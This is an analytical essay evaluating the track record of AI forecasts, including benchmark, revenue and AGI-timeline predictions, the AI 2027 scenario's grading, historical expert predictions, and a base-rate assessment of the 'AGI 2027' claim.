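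Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median probability of a higher rating was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score, a standard measure for such forecasts, is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. These three forecasts average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone could get by answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to show much about skill.

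Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. On average over seven questions, 77% of the ranges did, which is close to perfect calibration. But the share varied widely between questions, and was 87% for SWE-bench but only 58% for revenue. Little more than a third of respondents gave a usable range, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

People who expected HLMI by 2030 did slightly worse on the benchmark questions than people who expected it later. If the two groups were equally skilled, a difference at least this large would occur by chance 39% of the time. Few respondents expected HLMI after 2040, so the survey offers almost no evidence about how well people with long timelines forecast.

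Ajeya Cotra, who came third, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project finished 10th, 16th and 41st of the 413 people on the leaderboard, according to its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who finished 41st, ranked eighth among the 138 people who answered before o3 appeared. The three staff members did well partly because they expected faster progress on Cybench and less public concern than most respondents did.

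### Questions that AI overtook early

AI has already exceeded several of the LEAP panel's forecasts. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared its forecasts and his own with the outcomes in October 2026. The table also includes two results that the Forecasting Research Institute published.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | Todd expected 32%, more than most of the panel | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
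| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) at the end of 2026 | Todd expected 23%, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Medians of 3 to 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Share of work assisted by AI at the end of 2025 | About 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters expected $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
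| AI beats the superforecasters' mark on ForecastBench (a test of forecasting) | The median superforecaster expected this by 2028 | Probably level by July 2026 |

The first row is the most striking. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that in the panel's early surveys, only 23% of experts and 6% of the public thought AI would saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030. AI was close to doing so in a little over a year.

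The last row is less clear. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best systems' results were consistent with matching superforecasters' accuracy, which is short of beating it. Good Judgment, a company that works with superforecasters, had also objected to how the institute presented the 2028 forecast, arguing in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the full survey report differed greatly from the published summary.

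A tally made before the deadlines makes forecasters look too cautious. If someone predicts a score of 50% for the end of 2026, a higher score in March would show that the forecast was too low, but nobody can know it was too high until December. For example, Todd's own forecast that leading AI companies would reach $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 now looks too high, but it was not yet due when he wrote. This bias can't explain the FrontierMath result, however, because no later event could make that forecast right.

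Forecasters did worst on unsolved problems in mathematics. The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions, each with a million-dollar prize, and mathematicians had solved only one in the 25 years since the prizes were announced. The median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have done so in September 2026, less than two years after the survey.

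The survey's respondents may have put some probability on the 2020s even though their median was 2054. In August and September 2025, after AI had reached gold-medal standard at the olympiad, the LEAP panel's experts put the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd gave 7% for the end of 2027.

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) records the panelists' reasons. Those with low forecasts often relied on the problems' history, or argued that AI could apply known techniques but not invent the new concepts a solution would need. One mathematician pointed out that a Millennium problem can take a whole career, compared with an afternoon for olympiad problems. Those with high forecasts replied that proofs are easy to verify and that AI scores on hard mathematics were climbing fast. Several cited Google DeepMind's statement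 in January 2025 that it was close to solving one of the problems. They were right to give it weight, though sceptics dismissed it as corporate talk.

Some of the forecasts were low because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. Many panelists thought this made 2027 nearly impossible however capable AI became. They may be right about how the question resolves, but their answers are weak evidence of how capable they expected AI to be. The 20% forecast for 2030 is better evidence that the panel expected slower progress, because a solution published in 2026 would leave enough time for an award.

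### How AI 2027 has held up

The scenario *AI 2027* contains enough numbers and dates to be graded. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario, compares how fast each measure moved with its pace in the scenario. A pace of 1x means the measure was on schedule, and 0.5x means it moved half as fast. As a rough example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI's valuation reached that level in October, after about six months, so its pace was about a third of the scenario's.

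The authors had 15 such predictions, seven of them about computing power. Averaging all 15 gave a pace of 75%. They preferred to average within each category first, so that computing power would not dominate, and this gave about 65%. Their reason is sensible. The scenario placed the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence in 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. Dividing those periods by the pace gives new dates, which depend on the choice of average, as the next table shows.

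| Pace compared with the scenario | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |

The authors also expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly in later years. After they allowed for this, their February estimate ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

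By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo had more data and put the pace at about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures were included and how they were combined. Part of any change from February may come from the choice of measures, since by August the authors had dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. One of those was a clear miss. The scenario predicted that the top SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%.

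Revenue was the most accurate quantitative prediction. The scenario predicted that its leading company would have $18 billion in annualised revenue at the end of 2025, and OpenAI had about $20 billion. It predicted $38 billion for September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the predicted pace when compared with a run of the authors' model that matches the scenario, or 0.66 times when compared with the graph they originally published, which contained an error.

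The scenario's description of agents in 2025 also holds up well. In it, agents impressed people in demonstrations but made silly mistakes in practice and struggled to find a wide audience, while specialised coding agents began to change programmers' work. The scenario overstated the leading company's advantage over its competitors, putting it at three to nine months when the authors now think it was two months at most. It also had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but the authors have seen no sign of this.

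They graded their own work, and some of the predictions were vague enough to allow a generous grade. For example, the scenario had companies updating their models frequently, and a reader complained that it never defined "frequently". That reader had imagined daily or weekly retraining and would have given a lower mark. The numerical predictions are harder to grade generously, and other people can check them.

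The authors should have expected a pace below 100%, since their medians were later than the scenario's dates. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028. If that means mid-2028, it was about 39 months after publication, compared with 27 months for mid-2027, so events at about 70% of the scenario's pace would have matched his median.

In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to the speed of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. This is weaker evidence than the revenue figures. Three months earlier, the related measure of how much AI speeds up research software had lagged far behind the others, partly because the team had lowered its estimate of the initial speed-up. Such a large and quick reversal probably reflects poor measurement as much as faster research.

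### Company leaders and other public forecasters

Todd found that the heads of AI companies were the main group that had been too optimistic, though only slightly. Anyone who heard them say something would happen in six months, and assumed it would take six to 18, would have done well.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that records prominent predictions, is much harsher. By early September it had settled five of the 11 forecasts on its list and marked only one as correct. That one was a bet by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI would win olympiad gold by 2025. Company leaders made three of the four misses:

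- Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.
- Altman expected agents to join the workforce in 2025.
- Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

The two verdicts differ mainly because the Ledger scores whether an event happened by the deadline, while Todd considers how late it was. Amodei made his prediction in March 2025, with a deadline three to six months away. By October 2026, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code. He was probably about a year late if he meant code at leading AI companies, and later still if he meant all the code in the world. The Ledger is right to mark the prediction as a miss, but Todd is also right that it was a better guide than a forecast of a decade.

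"Only a little" understates the error, because something that takes 18 months instead of six has taken three times as long. Measured by that ratio, *AI 2027* was more accurate than the executives, since its events have taken roughly 1.1 to 1.4 times as long as described.

The Ledger's 20% success rate covers only five predictions, and the site looks for the loudest ones, which tend to be bold. The rate therefore shouldn't be taken as the accuracy of AI forecasters in general. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, made 69 predictions for the year ahead between 2018 and 2025, and counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. That 48% hit rate is hard to judge without probabilities, because it would be excellent if the predictions were long shots and poor if they were near-certainties.

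Other forecasts can only be partly scored so far. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted AGI by 2027 in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judges three of the essay's major predictions to be on track, one wrong and four unresolved. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fade.

### Why forecasts of capability ran low

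Todd names two mistakes in his own early forecasts. The first was expecting progress to fall back towards an older, slower trend. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last. So he often chose a number halfway between the two trends, but progress stayed on the faster one.

LEAP's spring 2026 forecasts of time horizons show how much this matters. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours for the end of the year, which matched METR's older seven-month doubling time. A four-month doubling time would have given about 6.4 hours. Todd, who had corrected his mistake by then, predicted six hours.

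Caution about a new trend is sometimes justified. Rides in Waymo's driverless taxis doubled every five months for two years, and then growth slowed sharply. But the experts already had more than a year of data on the faster trend in time horizons, and they seem to have given it almost no weight.

His second mistake was to treat benchmark scores as if they rise in a straight line. They usually follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly while nearly every problem is too hard, quickly in the middle, and slowly again near the top. Early in the curve, going from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster can allow for this by extending the logarithm of the odds of success, which rises steadily along such a curve:

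log(score ÷ (1 − score))

Scores on FrontierMath rose from 2% in late 2024 to about 41% a year later. Extending those two points in a straight line gives just under 70% for September 2026, while extending their log-odds the same way gives about 90%, much closer to the actual 94%.

This example makes the log-odds method look better than it is, because the result depends on the starting point. Epoch AI measured o3's score as 18.7% at best. If the forecast starts from that figure instead of 2%, the log-odds method gives about 61% for September 2026 and the straight line gives about 57%. So the shape of the curve can't be the whole explanation, and progress on these problems must also have sped up in 2026. Todd says he also gave too little weight to that possibility.

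The same curve can make forecasts too high near the top. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey expected SWE-bench Verified scores to rise quickly to near 90% because the benchmark had reached the steep part of the curve. The final score was 80.9%. Epoch AI found that the models it tested had solved only 87% of the problems between them. It isn't sure why scores stopped where they did, since faulty questions probably make up only 5% to 10% of the test.

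In mathematics, many forecasters, including Todd, also expected a long gap between AI answering hard questions with known answers and finding something new. That view was reasonable in 2025, and a better curve or a faster trend would not have corrected it.

### Where forecasts ran high

Forecasters most clearly overestimated how strongly the public would react to AI. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem was about three times the actual share. Some forecasters had expected worry about jobs and safety to surge. The AI Futures Project also counts public attention as the biggest error in *AI 2027*, though its staff think the poll question may be a poor measure. Someone who worries a lot about AI can still name the cost of living as the most important problem.

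The leaders expected AI to change jobs and economic growth faster than it did. Most other forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that it would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while. Altman's prediction about the workforce failed even though coding agents were selling well. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, was earning at a rate of over $500 million a year by September 2025.

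Forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue, even though the economy hardly changed. Revenue of $100 billion a year is only about a third of one per cent of US GDP, so these companies' sales could double or triple without much effect on national statistics. Customers also pay for tools before they reorganise their work around them. Epoch AI suggests that forecasts of AI's effects were less accurate than forecasts of benchmark scores partly because there is much less good data on those effects to extrapolate.

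Some of the boldest claims about jobs can't be scored yet. In May 2025 Amodei said AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, a window that ends in May 2030. LEAP's median expert, by contrast, expected the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the existing trend continued.

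## What past long-range predictions can tell us

Short-range forecasts of AI have mostly been too cautious, but the best-known long-range ones were far too bold. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, made one that sceptics have quoted ever since. In his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, he predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a person could do.

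Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources for *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* and dated Simon's prediction to 1960, which would put the deadline at 1980. He doubts that Simon meant anything like high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because in the same passage Simon expects people to keep a comparative advantage in rough physical work, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in face-to-face services. But people can have a comparative advantage even in work that machines do better. If a machine keeps accounts a hundred times as well as a person and digs twice as well, it still makes economic sense to have the person dig. Simon could therefore expect people to keep their jobs while also claiming that machines would be technically able to do them, and that technical claim was wrong by decades. He was right that rough physical work would be slow to automate.

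His colleagues made similar forecasts. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain was 20 years away, give or take a factor of one and a half. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation. The boldest quotation of the period, from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, may be fake. The journalist Brad Darrach reported that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contains obvious errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

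The field as a whole was less optimistic than its famous researchers. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected AI at the level of an adult human within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected it later than that. By 2022, everyone who had predicted 50 years or less was wrong on nearly any definition of human-level AI, though the 42% could still be right. Muehlhauser also found that few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, so experts haven't always said AI was twenty years away.

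### A study of 95 predictions

The usual evidence for that saying is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Two researchers had searched the literature for predictions about AI made since 1950 and found 257, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range and the median of a survey's answers, counting each survey as one prediction. He did not adjust for people who had predicted something slightly weaker or stronger than human-level AI.

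Armstrong and Sotala compared 62 predictions they classed as expert with 33 they classed as non-expert. Dates 16 to 25 years ahead were especially common in both groups, making up 34% of the expert predictions and 39% of the others. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from those of past failed predictions.

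The finding about experts rests on a mistake, though people still repeat it. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether a person was an expert. It had one for whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" instead of a model or an argument, and exactly 62 predictions carried that label. An expert who gave reasons was therefore counted as a non-expert. Good, Rodney Brooks and three others appeared in both groups, and the journalist Darrach was counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

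Armstrong sorted the data again by profession, which gave a different picture:

| Who made the prediction | AI 10–25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The people closest to the subject mostly gave earlier dates than everyone else. This doesn't show that they knew more, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it, and the groups are small.

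In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) argues that other evidence still supports the broader conclusion that experts predict AI dates badly. The strongest evidence is how much the experts disagreed. Their predictions were often fifty years apart, and when two predictions differ by that much, at least one is wrong by 25 years or more. Sotala also cites psychological research showing that people become good at judgements they make repeatedly and get quick feedback on. People who predict AGI usually get no such feedback.

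A forecast's resemblance to failed predictions is weaker evidence against it than it seems. People could wrongly predict an event in "about twenty years" many times before someone made the same prediction at the right time, and the correct prediction would look just like the failed ones. The 95 predictions were also far from independent. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in a graph of individual AI predictions came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, and a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012.

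Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. The theory failed, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

### Whether measured trends are different

Forecasters today can reasonably object that Simon's failure has little bearing on their own predictions. They can use time horizons, benchmark scores and estimates of uplift to measure how capable machines are and how fast they are improving, which Simon could not do. They will also find out within months if the trend they are relying on breaks.

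Critics of AI predictions provide some of the strongest support for this objection. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five well-known cases and concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that models do better than expert judgement. In their earlier paper, Armstrong and Sotala called Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, a wildly successful prediction.

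But Moore's law also shows the limits of the objection. Several forecasters combined it with an estimate of the brain's computing power to predict when human-level AI would arrive. The trend in chips held up for decades, but it could not show that a computer as powerful as a brain would think like one. Armstrong and Sotala accept such arguments only if the forecaster also shows that AI needs no new insights, which they found forecasters often did not do. Today's forecasts have a similar gap between the trend and the milestone, since nobody knows what time horizon would amount to an Automated Coder. Better measurement has made the trend much more reliable than anything Simon had, but getting from the trend to the milestone still depends on judgement, so the old failures remain a fair warning about that part of the forecast.

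### Long-range forecasts that did well

The best-known success is Daniel Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year scenario that he posted in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He and his *AI 2027* co-authors credit it with predicting the rise of chatbots, models that reason step by step, training runs costing $100 million, and sweeping American controls on chip exports. But Kokotajlo predicted that AI would reach expert-level play of the board game *Diplomacy* in 2025, and an AI from Meta came close in 2022. He also expected AI propaganda to divide the internet much more than it has.

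This success is evidence of skill, but readers heard about the scenario because it turned out well. Suppose 1,000 people write scenarios, and 50 of them have real insight. If each insightful writer has a 30% chance of writing one that looks prescient five years later, and everyone else has a 2% chance, we would expect 15 prescient scenarios from insightful writers and 19 from lucky ones. Looking prescient raises the chance that a writer is insightful from 5% to 44%, but luck is still the more likely explanation.

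A fairer test is how accurate the person's next predictions are, once people have started paying attention. Kokotajlo does well on it, judging by the grades for *AI 2027* and his ranking in the AI Digest survey. His record shows that he is good at predicting the next few years of AI, which is rare and useful. It doesn't yet show whether he can predict when AGI will arrive, because his 2021 scenario stopped before AGI and the AGI dates in *AI 2027* are still in the future.

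Another way to avoid selecting only forecasters who turned out to be right is to choose them before looking at their results. Cold Takes describes a review that did roughly this, selecting past futurists because they had predicted things similar to advances in AI. Such reviews are scarce because few past forecasts are suitable for them. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* looked for lessons in forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found few, partly because the forecasts were often too vague to judge.

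### Why a good record transfers poorly

No forecaster has a track record on AGI itself, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

One more resolved question may not tell us much about which forecasters are better. The 2022 forecasting tournament asked whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. If he does, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given that outcome 99% and the experts 91%, a ratio of only 1.09. Doubts about early dates for AGI therefore gain support slowly, over many years without AGI, although a single event could vindicate the early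 dates.

Researchers have therefore looked instead at whether people who forecast accurately over a few years share a view of the long run. In the tournament, the accurate forecasters did not. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks, including the risk from AI. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

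This result means that neither people who worry about AI nor people who don't can make the popular argument that the tournament's best forecasters agreed with them. But it doesn't show that forecasting skill is useless over long periods, because nobody yet knows whose long-term views are right. Even if the accurate forecasters had all agreed, they could all have been wrong.

The test may also have missed a real relationship. With 169 people, a measured correlation has a margin of error of about 0.15 either way. Luck in a small set of questions weakens it further:

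measured correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of the accuracy score)

If only a quarter of the variation in people's scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as 0.15, which is hard to tell from zero. Many of the questions were about energy or weapons, and the long-term estimates were about catastrophes rather than dates for AGI, so someone who expects AGI in 2030 and thinks it will be safe would count as an optimist. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, which should make the test stronger.

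### What revisions show

The way a forecaster revises predictions is also evidence, and it is available long before AGI arrives. The AI Futures Project has revised its dates often enough to make them worth tracing. In the table, AGI means Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Kokotajlo's 2024 date comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which gives it as his median for an "intelligence explosion", a closely related event.

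| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Winter 2025–26 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Near the start of 2028 | Near the start of 2028 |

The last row is approximate, because in November the group gave a range of probabilities centred on 50% for AGI before 2028, not a median date.

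The dates moved later in December 2025, when the group published a new model. Many other analysts had become more cautious that year. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* explains that more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models seemed to come from giving them longer to think, and companies could not keep increasing thinking time so quickly without many more chips. In April the dates moved earlier again. After testing of newer models, the AI Futures Project had cut its estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo had also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need. He based that change on judgement rather than measurement, and by the simple arithmetic used earlier it accounts for about six months of his shift. The main cause of the change in November was METR's report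 on Anthropic.

A sound forecaster can't know which way her next revision will go. If she expected next year's evidence to raise her probability, she should raise it now. In symbols, for any fixed event such as AGI before 2030:

chance today = sum of (chance of each piece of news × chance of AGI given that news)

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI before 2030 a 40% chance, and thinks there is a 25% chance that next year's models will be good enough to make her raise this to 70%. If they aren't, she must lower it to 30%, because 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%. She will probably revise downwards, but an upward revision would be three times as large, so the average change she expects is zero.

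When a forecaster revises a date many times in the same direction, it is a sign that they keep missing something. For example, in 1959 I. J. Good expected a useful artificial brain in about 1979, and by 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994. His date had moved 15 years later in 11 years, although his target had also become harder. Elon Musk's recent dates have moved later by almost a year for each year that has passed.

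Median dates need more careful interpretation than probabilities, because a forecaster's median can move later without her having made a mistake. If she gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving each year, provided it hasn't arrived already, her median is always about six and a half years away. Each year without AGI therefore moves her median date a year later, even though her view hasn't changed. The same shift would count heavily against someone who had been nearly sure that AGI was two years away.

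Kokotajlo and Lifland have sometimes lengthened their timelines and sometimes shortened them, so their record shows no steady drift. Kokotajlo's median is now close to where it was in April 2025. Commentators were wrong to treat the December lengthening as an admission of failure, and it would also be wrong to treat the November shortening as proof that the original scenario was right.

Revising in both directions doesn't prove that the revisions were sound, because a forecaster who overreacts to every new model will also move back and forth. If a forecaster starts with probability p, the squares of all later revisions should add up, on average, to p × (1 − p) by the time the answer is known. Starting from 50%, that is 0.25. A move from 50% to 80% adds 0.09, so three moves of that size add 0.27, slightly more than the expected total. Checking the AI Futures forecasts this way would require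 their probabilities for one fixed year at every update, with the same definition and the same assumption about slowdowns.

Other forecasts have shifted more steadily. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the dates predicted by surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved earlier over the past five years, and argues that this agreement strengthens the signal. The shift does suggest that forecasters were too slow to respond to progress. But the methods aren't independent, since they all respond to the same new AI models, and simply extending the trend assumes that forecasters haven't learned from it.

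### Applying this to "AGI 2027"

These lessons suggest five questions to ask of any AGI forecast:

1. Is the target defined?
2. Which assumption carries the date?
3. What would count against the forecast, and by when?
4. How did the forecaster's earlier predictions score?
5. How far does the evidence justify moving from a base rate?

The investor Nathan Benaich publishes the State of AI Report every October, which makes about ten predictions for the following year. The last of the nine predictions in 2026 is, in full, "AGI 2027."

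The prediction does not define AGI. The State of AI Report says each of its predictions will have a named event, a threshold and a deadline, but this one has only a deadline. Even the deadline is unclear, because Benaich normally grades his predictions in the next October's report, when 2027 will have nearly three months left. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a post on the blog Prism Agenda, Jason Lee (2026) calls the prediction impossible to grade because one reader will say that AGI is already here, another that it is far away, and neither can prove the other wrong. He allows that leaving out a definition might be the honest choice when nobody agrees on one, but that disagreement would be a reason to forecast something else. To go further, a reader has to supply a target, such as LEAP's system that beats nine professionals in ten at office work, without the vote.

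The date seems to rest on the assumption that AI's share of AI research will keep rising quickly. Lee reports that the only reason given is that AI is progressing very fast. In the accompanying essay in *State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) cites an Anthropic index showing that Claude led under 1% of the company's measured model research in February and 26% in August. Extending this in a straight line gives 100% in February 2028, slightly after the predicted date. Extending the log-odds in a straight line instead gives over 90% as early as February 2027. However, people still set the tasks and supervise the work, and Benaich writes that nobody has yet demonstrated sustained, fully autonomous self-improvement. He also offers no argument that an AI able to do Anthropic's research could do an accountant's or a lawyer's job, which the prediction requires.

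Signs of whether a forecast for next year is right should appear well before the deadline. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* looked for such signs in the case of Anthropic's vague date. It defined the prediction more precisely, worked out what would have to happen in the intervening months, and put the chance at about 6%. Two of Benaich's other predictions, listed in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), are useful checks. One is that an autonomous AI team that chooses its own agenda will beat human-led model research given equal time and computing power. The other is that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, without a new model. An AI that could do nearly all office work should manage both. If neither has happened by next summer, and models still fall short of the standard that Epoch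 AI sets for its own staff, "AGI 2027" will be very doubtful.

Benaich's record is unusually open. Of his graded predictions, 48% have been hits, but only two in ten were in his latest batch. This hit rate doesn't imply a 48% chance of AGI, since his typical prediction is much less ambitious. He did better on research and industry than on investment and geopolitics. By his own account, the misses were mostly errors of timing. In 2021, for instance, he predicted that Anthropic would establish itself as a third pole of AGI research within a year, and it did so later than that. Timing errors are especially serious for "AGI 2027", which is almost entirely a claim about the year. He also invests in AI companies, including several robotics developers.

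That leaves the base rate. A simple rule for something that has not happened in n years gives its chance of happening in the next m years as

m ÷ (n + m + 1)

AI research has gone 70 years without producing AGI, counting from the 1956 Dartmouth conference that named the field. From that start date, the rule gives a 1.5% chance of AGI in the 13 months to the end of 2027. Counting from 2012, when deep learning took off, raises the chance to 6.7%.

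The rule doesn't account for recent progress, so it can be badly out of date. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859, as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could date, though they said its age suggested it would not be solved soon. The rule would have given it an 8% chance of being solved within 14 years, but it was solved in November 2026 with the help of AI.

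To account for recent progress, a reader can ask how unusual 2026 has been. Suppose the run-up to AGI would certainly look as fast as this year has, and that two of the 70 years since 1956 looked equally fast but were not followed by AGI. A year this fast would then be certain if AGI were near and have a one in 35 chance otherwise, so the evidence multiplies the odds of AGI by 35. The table gives the resulting chance of AGI by the end of 2027.

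| Earlier years that looked as fast | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 35% | 34% |
| Five | 18% | 17% |
| Ten | 10% | 9% |

The result depends mainly on how many earlier years count as equally fast. The starting year hardly matters, because a longer history lowers the base rate but makes a fast year more unusual. Someone impressed by METR's finding at Anthropic might count two such years or even fewer, while someone who remembers the excitement over GPT-4 and the first reasoning models might count five. For AGI limited to office work, moving from under 2% to between 10% and 35% is therefore defensible. The increase should be much smaller if AGI must also do physical work, since robots have shown nothing comparable this year. A flat prediction like "AGI 2027" implies a probability of roughly 90%, and to reach that, the evidence would have to multiply the odds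 by nearly 600.
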